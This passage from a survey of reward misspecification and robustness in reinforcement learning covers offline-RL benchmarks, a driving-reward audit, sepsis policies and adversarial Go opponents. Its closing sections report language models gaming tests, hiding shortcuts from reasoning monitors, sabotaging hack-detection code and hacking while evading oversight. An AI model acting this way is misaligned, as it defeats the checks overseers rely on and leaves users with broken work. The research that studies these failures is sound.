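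A *behavior-cloning penalty* instead acts directly on the policy. In TD3+BC, a simple algorithm of this kind described by Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Q-Learning*, the policy maximizes

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\lVert\pi(s)-a_{\text{data}}\rVert^2$$

Suppose the recorded action is 0, with an estimate of 5, and an unseen action is 1, with an estimate of 6. With $\lambda=0.5$ they score 2.5 and 2, so the policy keeps the recorded action. With $\lambda$ above 1 it would switch. Houssaini and colleagues point out that the imitation penalty gives a deterministic policy only one target per state. If human operators steered left around a pillar half the time and right the other half, driving straight into the pillar would give the lowest imitation error.

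### Thinning, corrupting and changing the environment

Experimenters thin a dataset, or use one that a different policy collected, to test how much a learned policy depends on the data's coverage. They corrupt some of the entries to test how much it depends on accurate records. They also change the environment after learning to test whether the policy can withstand a distribution shift, as in the earlier experiments with frozen policies.

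Most of these experiments use D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots. "Expert" data come from a well-trained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one, and "random" data from an untrained one. "Medium-replay" data contain everything collected while training a policy to the medium level. Scores usually run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) corrupted 30 percent of the recorded states in medium-replay data for three robots, then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the data. With the smaller dataset, the average score fell from 37 to 4 for CQL, from 28 to 10 for IQL, and from 42 to 20 for the *decision transformer*, which predicts the next action from the preceding steps and a target return. The corruption rate was the same in both cases, so the loss came from having less data.

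### Good policies from meaningless rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewards in 15 D4RL datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed, and trained five algorithms on the modified datasets. The table gives average scores under the true reward, over ten seeds, for ATAC, an algorithm with strong built-in pessimism.

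| Dataset | Policy that collected it | Plain imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
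| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium data for Hopper, the policies trained with wrong rewards all scored above 90, about twice the score of the policy that collected the data, which fell after 457 steps on average. The policy trained with zero reward stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed, even though its reward did not favor staying upright.

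Li and colleagues explain this by a combination of pessimism and biased data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody wrote down:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\right]\le 0$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the recorded reward, and $c_t$ is 1 if the state-action pair at step $t$ is missing from the data and 0 otherwise. In the Hopper data, a recording ends when the robot falls, so a policy must keep the robot upright to stay within the data for long. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct".

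ATAC can work even with a negated reward because its settings let value estimates go as low as twice the worst return that the recorded reward allows. If the worst reward is −1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, standing forever is worth −100 at worst, but ATAC can rate an unfamiliar state as low as −200, so it keeps standing.

The main theorem requires that every policy that nearly solves this constrained problem also performs well under the true reward. Much of the conclusion follows directly from that condition, and a designer can't use the theorem to determine which datasets satisfy it.

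### Where the effect fails

HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so staying within the data doesn't favor good running. With the mixed medium and expert data, the wrong rewards led to scores well below those of plain imitation. The medium-replay data for Hopper contain many ways to stay upright, and training with the true reward was much better at selecting a good one. More varied data can therefore make a policy more sensitive to errors in the reward, even though they improve what it could achieve with a correct reward.

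IQL gained little from the effect. If all rewards are zero, $Q$ and $V$ are ideally zero too, so every recorded action gets the same weight and the policy just imitates the data. On the Hopper medium dataset, IQL scored 53.1 with zero rewards, and plain imitation scored 53.3.

Li and colleagues also deleted the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets with wrong rewards, because a learner could otherwise stay within the data by falling. To measure the effect of this deletion separately, they combined it with the true reward. ATAC then scored 18.8 on the random data for Hopper, so most of its rise from 5.6 to 22.6 with zero rewards came from deleting the falls. On the medium data for Walker2d, CQL scored 81.4 with the original data, 2.0 with zero rewards, and 2.1 with the true reward but no falls, so its drop isn't evidence that it is sensitive to rewards. Li and colleagues also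 used the true score to choose the strength of pessimism for each dataset and each wrong reward, which a designer with only a faulty reward couldn't do.

For 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm, Li and colleagues modified the benchmark so that recorded episodes ended when the arm succeeded, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. Trained with negated rewards, ATAC inserted a peg in 92 percent of trials, compared with 82 percent with the true reward and 58 percent by imitation. But in a task that required inserting an object by hand, success fell from 80 to 36 percent with zero rewards. They note that the original benchmark, where all episodes have the same length, generally doesn't have this length bias.

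The same mechanism can enforce a safety limit without a cost function. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets for simulated vehicles and ran ATAC on the rest. ATAC met the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, while the best specialized safe method for each task met it on 7. But in all four tasks that involved circling, ATAC's cost was about 3 to 6 times the limit. These results used only three seeds.

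Biased data can also stop a designer's change to the reward from working. If the logs contain only trips on which operators pushed through crowds, a pessimistic robot won't learn to wait when the designer adds a penalty for bumps, because waiting never appears in the data.

### Datasets that cannot test a reward

These results mean that a good score in an offline experiment may not be evidence of a good reward design. For example, if an experimenter trained ATAC on the medium Hopper data with a flawed proxy and got a score of 90, they would learn almost nothing about the proxy, because ATAC scores just as high when every reward is set to zero.

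*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) found that rewards are often unnecessary with expert data, but that using zero or constant rewards considerably reduced performance with random or multi-task data. One such dataset recorded an agent traveling to randomly chosen places in a maze. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that replacing the true reward with zeros or a constant worked about as well, or better, on many standard datasets, and proposed new tasks where the reward matters.

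Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. They estimate the bias of a dataset as

$$\frac{J^*}{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}})}$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible return, and they count the bias as infinite if the denominator isn't positive. Taking 100 as the best score, the medium Hopper data get about 11.8 and the mixed HalfCheetah data about 1.7. A low value means that at least one wrong reward does serious harm, so the dataset can help to distinguish good rewards from bad ones. The estimate depends on the algorithm and requires running the policies, so it suits a benchmark better than a hospital's records.

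### Corrupted records

Liu and colleagues propose Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery (ADG), which repairs a dataset before any policy trains on it. ADG uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. One model identifies the entries that look corrupted. A second learns from the remaining entries and then reconstructs the suspicious ones.

The researchers added random noise of up to one standard deviation to 30 percent of the data, either to the states alone or to states, actions and rewards together. The table shows average scores on 12 tasks, six of which used only 1 or 10 percent of the original data. RIQL and RDT are versions of IQL and the decision transformer (DT) designed to withstand corrupted data.

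| Algorithm | States corrupted | After repair | All three corrupted | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 | 19.0 | 34.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 | 40.2 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| DT | 45.0 | 58.3 | 32.7 | 41.0 |
| RDT | 51.9 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

Repairing the corrupted data helped every algorithm on average. CQL had the largest relative gain, more than tenfold, but its score remained very poor. Deleting the corrupted entries did not fully restore performance, particularly in small datasets, and the sequence models failed when their trajectories had gaps.

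Liu and colleagues also tested noise optimized to lower the estimates of a pretrained value network. When only states were corrupted, four of the five algorithms scored slightly or considerably higher under this adversarial noise than under random noise. IQL, for example, scored 32.2 under adversarial noise and 24.9 under random noise. Evidently, an attack on one value network is not necessarily the worst case for another learner.

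ADG needs many clean entries to learn what normal data look like. If a loose sensor shifts every reading by the same amount, no clean entries remain, and ADG would probably treat the error as normal.

He and colleagues studied policies that learn first offline and then online. They corrupted 30 percent of the offline data and, during online training, half of the trajectories. The robot received correct observations while acting, and the errors entered only when the system stored its experience. The following averages cover three robots, with five seeds each.

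| What they corrupted | IQL, offline only | RIQL, offline only | RIQL after online training | RPEX after online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 35.3 | 43.4 | 22.5 | 42.0 |
| Actions | 67.0 | 68.4 | 64.8 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 58.1 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 91.6 |
| Next states | 17.6 | 55.5 | 62.3 | 63.9 |

A method called RPEX freezes the offline policy and trains a second one alongside it. Each policy proposes an action, and RPEX usually picks the one with the higher estimated value. RPEX also penalizes below-average actions more heavily when the policy proposing them rarely chooses them, because corruption tends to give many bad actions a small probability. For example, before scaling, an action valued 1 below average gets a penalty of 2 if its policy chooses it half the time, and 100 if its policy chooses it 1% of the time.

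RPEX raised the average score from 58.4 to 75.2, whereas continued training of RIQL lowered it to 54.9. The gain came mostly from the cases with corrupted actions or rewards. With corrupted observations, even RPEX ended slightly below its starting score, and ordinary online training cut the score almost in half. More experience can therefore make a policy worse if the system records it inaccurately.

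Houssaini and colleagues instead replaced 20, 30 or 40 percent of the actions with random ones during data collection. If the robot carried out those actions, as their description suggests, the records were accurate but showed worse behavior. Their method, DriftQL, generates several candidate actions, pulls them towards the recorded action and pushes them away from each other, so it can keep both routes around the pillar as options. With eight seeds, DriftQL had the highest success rate at every corruption level in a task with a robot arm and a cube. In a large maze, an older method, ReBRAC, did better at the milder levels, and DriftQL led only at 40 percent.

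### Motor faults after offline training

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) left the training data unaltered and changed the robot's motor commands after training. They multiplied each command by a factor that stayed fixed throughout an episode, between 0.7 and 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and between 0.5 and 1.5 for Ant. They either drew the factors at random or searched for the combination that lowered the return most. The table compares the average returns of three offline algorithms trained on expert data with those of three online ones.

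| Robot | Training | No fault | Random fault | Worst fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Under the worst faults, the offline HalfCheetah policies kept 6 percent of their return and the online ones kept 58 percent. The offline policies ran much faster before the faults, and a faster gait may be easier to disrupt. Speed can't explain the result for Ant, where the offline policies started with lower returns and still lost more. On Hopper, both groups kept about 15 percent, so the evidence that offline policies are more vulnerable comes mainly from two of the three robots. Random faults produced much smaller differences.

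Limited data coverage seems to explain part of the vulnerability. When Ayabe and colleagues added medium data to the expert data for Ant, the return without a fault hardly changed (4,323), but the return under the worst fault rose from −1,280 to 1,459. For HalfCheetah, the worst-fault return rose from 595 to 1,817. The combined datasets were also twice as large, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. For Hopper, the published average is 700, but the three scores it summarizes average 462, compared with 376 for expert data alone.

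They also altered the actions in the expert data to prepare the policies for faults. Random alterations made little consistent difference, but adversarial ones greatly reduced the policies' returns even without a fault. HalfCheetah's return fell from 10,814 to 857.

This isn't surprising, because the altered data kept the original rewards and next states. Suppose a fault reduces a motor to 70 percent of its strength. A recorded command of 1.0 becomes 0.7 in the altered data, but the recorded result is still that of a command of 1.0 at full strength. The policy learns to send 0.7, which the fault then reduces to 0.49. To compensate, it should have learned to send about 1.43. The experiment shows that relabeling actions this way doesn't help, but it didn't use data from robots that had faulty motors. Ayabe and colleagues note that earlier work on making offline policies robust to changes after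 training dealt mainly with altered observations, not altered actions.

### Data from one robot for use on another

Sometimes the designer knows that the dataset comes from a different robot and also has a little data from the new one. *MOBODY* (2025) models this problem with two environments that share states, actions and rewards but differ in their transition dynamics. It learns one representation of the states for both environments but models the effects of actions separately for each.

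*Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses D4RL data from normal robots and tests policies on robots with altered bodies, restricted joints or different friction. Each task provides 5,000 steps of data from the altered robot, which is only five full-length HalfCheetah episodes. *ODRL* (2024), a benchmark for the wider problem where either environment may be online or offline, found that no existing method performed best under every kind of dynamics shift. Its tests mainly transfer policies between simulators, but a real robot may differ from its simulator in several ways at once. All these tests measure how well a method adapts with some data from the new conditions, so good results don't show that a policy would keep working after an unexpected change.

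### Estimating a policy's return from logs

The experiments above all end by running the policy in a simulator. Where that isn't possible, as in the treatment of sepsis, *off-policy evaluation* estimates the return of a new policy $\pi$ from logs that another policy $b$ produced. The basic method is *importance sampling*:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{b(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right]\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t^i$$

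The product gives more weight to logged episodes that the new policy would be more likely than $b$ to produce. If $b$ is known and has a nonzero probability of taking any action that $\pi$ might take, the estimate is correct on average.

Importance sampling can still be useless for long episodes. Suppose the operators choose between two actions at random, and the new policy chooses the first with probability 0.9. Each step multiplies the episode's weight by 1.8 or 0.2. After 20 steps, a typical episode has a weight of about 0.00004, while about one in a million has a weight of 127,000. Most samples therefore give an estimate that is far too low, and a few give one far too high.

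If every episode has a return of 1, the variance of a single episode's weighted return after $T$ steps is $1.64^T-1$. A standard error of 0.1 then requires about 14,000 episodes of 10 steps, or about 2 million episodes of 20 steps. Even if the new policy chooses the first action with probability 0.55, the same standard error requires about 2 million episodes when each has 1,000 steps.

Capping the weights reduces variance but introduces bias. Another approach learns a value function for the new policy from the logs, but this function can be wrong about actions missing from the logs. *Doubly robust* estimators combine a value function with importance weights and are correct on average if either is accurate. Li and colleagues borrowed this term for their finding that offline learning can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a helpful bias.

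More data would solve the variance problem but wouldn't show which policy is fragile. The formula leaves out the transition probabilities because they cancel when the logs and the new policy share an environment. For a changed environment with dynamics $P'$, each step would need an extra factor, $P'(s'\mid s,a)/P(s'\mid s,a)$, and logs from the old environment contain no information about $P'$. In the earlier example with ten floors, a perfect estimate from dry-floor logs would rank policy A, which fails on fresh wax, above the steadier policy B. The estimate would also use the recorded reward, so it couldn't reveal a flaw in that reward.

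The need for tuning limits how far benchmark results apply to real offline projects. In Houssaini and colleagues' large maze, performance collapsed late in training when a setting tied the policy too loosely to the data. They recommend tuning this setting for each environment, which is easy in a simulator. A designer with only logs would have to detect the collapse through off-policy evaluation, whose estimate would be least reliable at that point because the policy had moved away from the data.

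## Evidence from audits, medicine, games and language models

The policies discussed so far acted only in simulators, except for a few on physical robots, such as those in the tests of SPiDR. The experimenters also usually chose both the flaw and the measure of its harm. Published rewards, hospital records and commercial AI systems show what happens when designers pursue their own goals and mistakes have real consequences. But this evidence usually lacks a control group or a known true reward, so it is harder to tell what caused a failure or how much harm it did.

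### Published rewards for autonomous driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the rewards in 19 publications. The publications include every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that the researchers found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues that specialize in driving. The researchers studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to their authors, and developed eight checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

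| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a style of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 encouraged a style; none of the 8 of these studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank two trips in the opposite order from people? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept more risk than people would? | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
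| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, one milder one |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper omit part of the problem, such as the discount factor? | 9 of 10 |

The first check is for rewards that score how the car drives instead of the results. Some of the 13 papers rewarded staying near the center of the lane, and one penalized changing lanes. A car that avoids lane changes may fail to move away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Potential shaping, described earlier, would have guided learning without changing which policy is best, but none of the eight papers mentioned such a guarantee.

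For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher return. This usually indicates that the reward for progress before a crash outweighs the penalty for crashing.

The third check calculates how often a car could crash before the reward would favor leaving it parked. Under the earlier driving reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, a car that completes five trips for every crash breaks even with a parked car. If a trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 100,000. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could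 crash 2,000 times as often as the audit's rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score at least as well as a parked car.

With such a large penalty, a car that still drives badly might learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also note that one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

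These results concern rewards, not the policies trained on them. A reward that ranks crashing above staying parked may rank arriving safely above both, so a policy trained on it could still drive well. Most of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail also compared policies by measures other than return. When those policies crashed often, a reader can't tell whether the reward encouraged crashing or training failed to maximize the reward.

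Trial and error may explain why the audit found so few loopholes. If a car had learned to drive in circles to collect rewards for progress, its designers would have noticed and changed the reward. The final reward may still be unsafe. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train longer once they have settled on a reward, and longer training can make a flaw harmful, as it did in Riverraid.

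The audit is consistent with the laboratory evidence that experienced people write flawed rewards and tune them by trial and error. It also shows that these flaws get into papers published at good venues. It doesn't measure how much worse the cars drove as a result, which the simulator experiments could measure.

Official performance measures have similar problems. California requires companies to report how many miles their cars cover per disengagement, which occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A driver who takes over early lowers that figure but may prevent a collision, so a company that tried to maximize miles per disengagement could make its tests more dangerous.

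### Sepsis policies learned from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* cites World Health Organization figures that it was involved in 11 million deaths in 2017. Doctors often give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about doses. Sepsis is a natural subject for offline reinforcement learning because of this disagreement and because hospitals hold many records of different treatments.

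The best-known policy is the AI Clinician, which its developers explain in detail in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the system groups patients into 750 states based on vital signs, laboratory results and similar data. For each state, it picks the one of 25 treatments that its model predicts will reduce deaths the most.

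Survival is a much less debatable goal than staying near the center of a lane. The harder problem is finding out whether a policy would achieve it. Researchers have to rely on off-policy evaluation, and *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains that this can give a high score to an obviously terrible policy that never treats critically ill patients.

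For example, suppose a hospital has 100 mildly ill patients, who all survive with or without treatment, and 100 critically ill ones, of whom 60 die despite treatment. Each survival scores 1 and each death −1, so the doctors' average is 0.4. The doctors treat every critically ill patient and a random half of the mildly ill ones. The new policy treats no one, so importance sampling gives every treated patient a weight of zero, which removes all 60 deaths from the calculation. The 50 untreated patients each get a weight of 2, which gives the new policy an estimated average of 0.5, better than the doctors'. If 90 of the 100 critically ill patients would die without treatment, the new policy's real average would be 0.1.

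The estimate fails because the new policy would leave critically ill patients untreated, and the records contain no such patients. Real records contain a few, often because the family has decided to stop treatment, and these unusual cases then largely determine the estimate. Hospitals also don't record how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment, so researchers have to estimate these probabilities to use importance sampling. The same paper cites earlier arguments that all forms of off-policy evaluation are unreliable for sepsis.

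*Trajectory Inspection* (2020) has clinicians compare a patient's real course in hospital with the course that a learned model predicts under its own policy. The paper applies this method to a sepsis policy and finds that the model was biased towards predicting discharge. It sometimes predicted that patients would go home without first coming off vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. The policy also favored high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients in the data had received them.

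Small samples could easily produce such a preference. The 750 states and 25 treatments make 18,750 combinations, many of which will be rare. Suppose only three patients in some state got a high dose and the true survival rate is 60 percent. All three would survive 22 percent of the time, and the dose would then look perfect. Pessimism is meant to prevent such overestimates.

The choice of reward also matters in medicine. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* notes that researchers typically develop and evaluate a policy with a single reward function. If that function counts only deaths, for example, the evaluation can't show whether the policy leaves more survivors with damaged kidneys.

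Newer work has better safeguards but still relies on the same kind of evidence. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used conservative Q-learning to choose each day's steroid dose. It trained the policy on one database of hospital records and validated it on another. This is a useful test of whether the policy depends on the quirks of one set of records, but both databases show only what happened under doctors' decisions. Doctors also respond to things that records omit, such as how a patient looks, so patients whose treatment happened to match the policy may have been healthier from the start.

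In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive-care clinicians considered real past cases with recommendations from the AI Clinician. They often accepted part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest. A policy's benefit in use therefore depends on which parts doctors follow, and an estimate that assumes they follow all of it could be too high or too low. A trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without the recommendations would measure the combined effect of the policy and the doctors' decisions. The retrospective studies of the AI Clinician and of steroid doses can't replace such a trial. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* judged that use at the bedside was still a long way off.

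### New opponents for superhuman Go programs

In Go, the stakes are low, but nobody disputes the true reward because the rules determine who wins. The rules stay the same between training and deployment, but the opponent changes, and the opponent's moves are part of the environment's transition dynamics. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo. They won more than 97 percent of games against a version that searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Training them took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. They won by finding positions that KataGo badly misjudges, and their general play is weak enough that they lose to human amateurs. Human experts learned to exploit the same weakness, which several other superhuman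 programs share.

This is an extreme case of the difference between average and worst-case performance. KataGo would do extremely well on any test set of games against strong human players, so such a test would not reveal the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether further training could remove this weakness. In one defense, KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games from positions that had caused losses. In another, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent to beat the program and training the program to beat that opponent. They then trained new opponents against the finished programs. The results below against these new opponents are for programs that searched 512 positions per move.

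| Defense | Result against earlier opponents | Games lost to a new opponent | Computation to train the new opponent, relative to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected starting positions | No losses to the original opponent | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of training | Losses in the low single digits | 81% | Less than 5% |

Both defenses worked against the opponents they targeted and failed against new ones. More search helped, but even when the programs examined 65,536 positions per move, a May 2024 version of KataGo lost 56 percent of its games to another new opponent, and the nine-round program lost 42 percent to the last opponent in its series.

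Most of the new opponents exploited variations of the original weakness. Human players find the differences subtle and can defend against all the variations about equally well, but the programs did not generalize from one to the next. Their training games against such opponents may have lacked variety, since each round used a single opponent with a single style. The rarity of these games doesn't fully explain the failure, because the nine-round program played 18 percent of its training games against the latest opponent, while in CoinRun altering just 2 percent of levels made a large difference.

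Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches. They trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it reached professional strength but had the same weakness. They now suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never encounter the situations it misjudges.

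The results agree with the simulator experiments, in which training against an adversary or on extra robustness data helped with some changes but not others. They also show that testing such methods only against earlier opponents can be misleading, because the retrained program would have seemed robust against the nine earlier opponents and its weakness showed up only against one trained afterwards.

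These opponents had the unusual advantage of training against a frozen copy of the program and querying its network as often as they liked. The percentages therefore show how badly a program can do against a determined attacker, not how often it would lose to ordinary players. The nine-round program was harder to exploit than the original when it searched deeply, so the defense had some value.

### A penalty on written reasoning

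Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. In the announcement *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The detailed figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

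During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The three figures measure different things. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, the model took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80 of them. Mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only about 10 percent. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen those words fall by 61 percent, while silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46.

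This case has a comparison run, which most evidence from real systems lacks. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning is probably why the model mentioned its shortcuts less. The comparison is weaker evidence about the 26 percent rise in signs of hacking, because the quoted result for the second run covers only what the model wrote. Those signs are also an indirect measure, so the true increase in shortcuts could be larger or smaller.

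The case closely matches the simulator experiments with flawed proxies. The designers wanted fewer shortcuts, but part of the training signal rewarded reasoning that didn't look like a shortcut, and the model improved on that measure without improving on the goal. The training also made the model's reasoning less useful for detecting shortcuts. The traffic simulator has no equivalent, since anyone inspecting the simulation can see that a car has stopped on a ramp. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

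### Benchmarks that cannot show a difference

Developers usually train a language model on a benchmark's training split and report its score on the test split. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (October 2025) examined how much this separation reveals. It used reinforcement learning to train models on the training split and, for comparison, on the test split itself. It calls the difference between the two test scores the *Oracle Performance Gap*.

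Models scored nearly the same on the test whether they were trained on the training set or on the test questions themselves, although training on the test should give an unfair advantage. The small gap could mean that the models learned a general skill, or that the two splits are so similar that the test doesn't require one. The researchers therefore changed the difficulty, distribution and premises of the questions, and models with strong benchmark scores struggled.

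This agrees with the robot experiments on LIBERO, where high scores on nearly unchanged tasks also hid weaknesses.

A small gap may also come from familiarity with the type of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives models some reinforcement learning on a benchmark's questions, without the correct answers, before comparing the models. To check for overfitting, it trains on one half of the questions and tests on both halves, and the scores are almost identical. If much of what training adds is familiarity with a type of question, training on either half, or on either split, will provide it.

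A model may also have seen the test questions before reinforcement learning began. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, built a set of arithmetic problems that no model could have encountered. On these problems, accurate rewards raised a model above its original ability, but random or incorrect rewards did not. They found a different pattern on MATH-500, a widely used public test, and warned that contaminated benchmarks can make results unreliable.

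The control that Li and colleagues recommend for offline robot data, training with deliberately wrong rewards, is therefore useful for language models too.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behavior

In the traffic simulator, a policy that hacked its reward could harm only the simulated traffic, but a language model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also answers questions, writes other software and works with people. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studies how learning to cheat affects this other behavior.

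The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. As expected, the model learned to cheat on the tests that graded its programs. It also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, for instance by cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code about 12 percent of the time.

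Three remedies helped. The first was to prevent the cheating, so that training never rewarded it. The second was to make the model's safety training more varied. Safety training with ordinary conversations had made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. This fits the experiments on changed environments, where practice under one set of conditions often gave little protection under another.

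In the third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, researchers leave the reward unchanged and tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other bad behavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. A likely explanation is that a model that cheats without permission also learns to disregard what people want, whereas permission makes cheating consistent with following instructions. Researchers resolved a similar ambiguity in CoinRun by moving the coin, while here they changed only whether cheating counted as disobedience.

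The study compared several training conditions, so it provides better evidence of cause than most work on commercial systems. It can't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers told the model how to cheat. Even with the remedy, the model keeps cheating, which is a problem for a developer who wants working programs.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that reward hacking can spread without reinforcement learning. After models were trained on examples of hacking that did only minor harm, their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the models did not have to generalize as far as Anthropic's did. Without any such training, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini each hacked successfully on more than half of the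 tasks in which hacking required doing serious harm and evading oversight. An evaluator who tested only the trained models would have attributed all of their hacking to the training.
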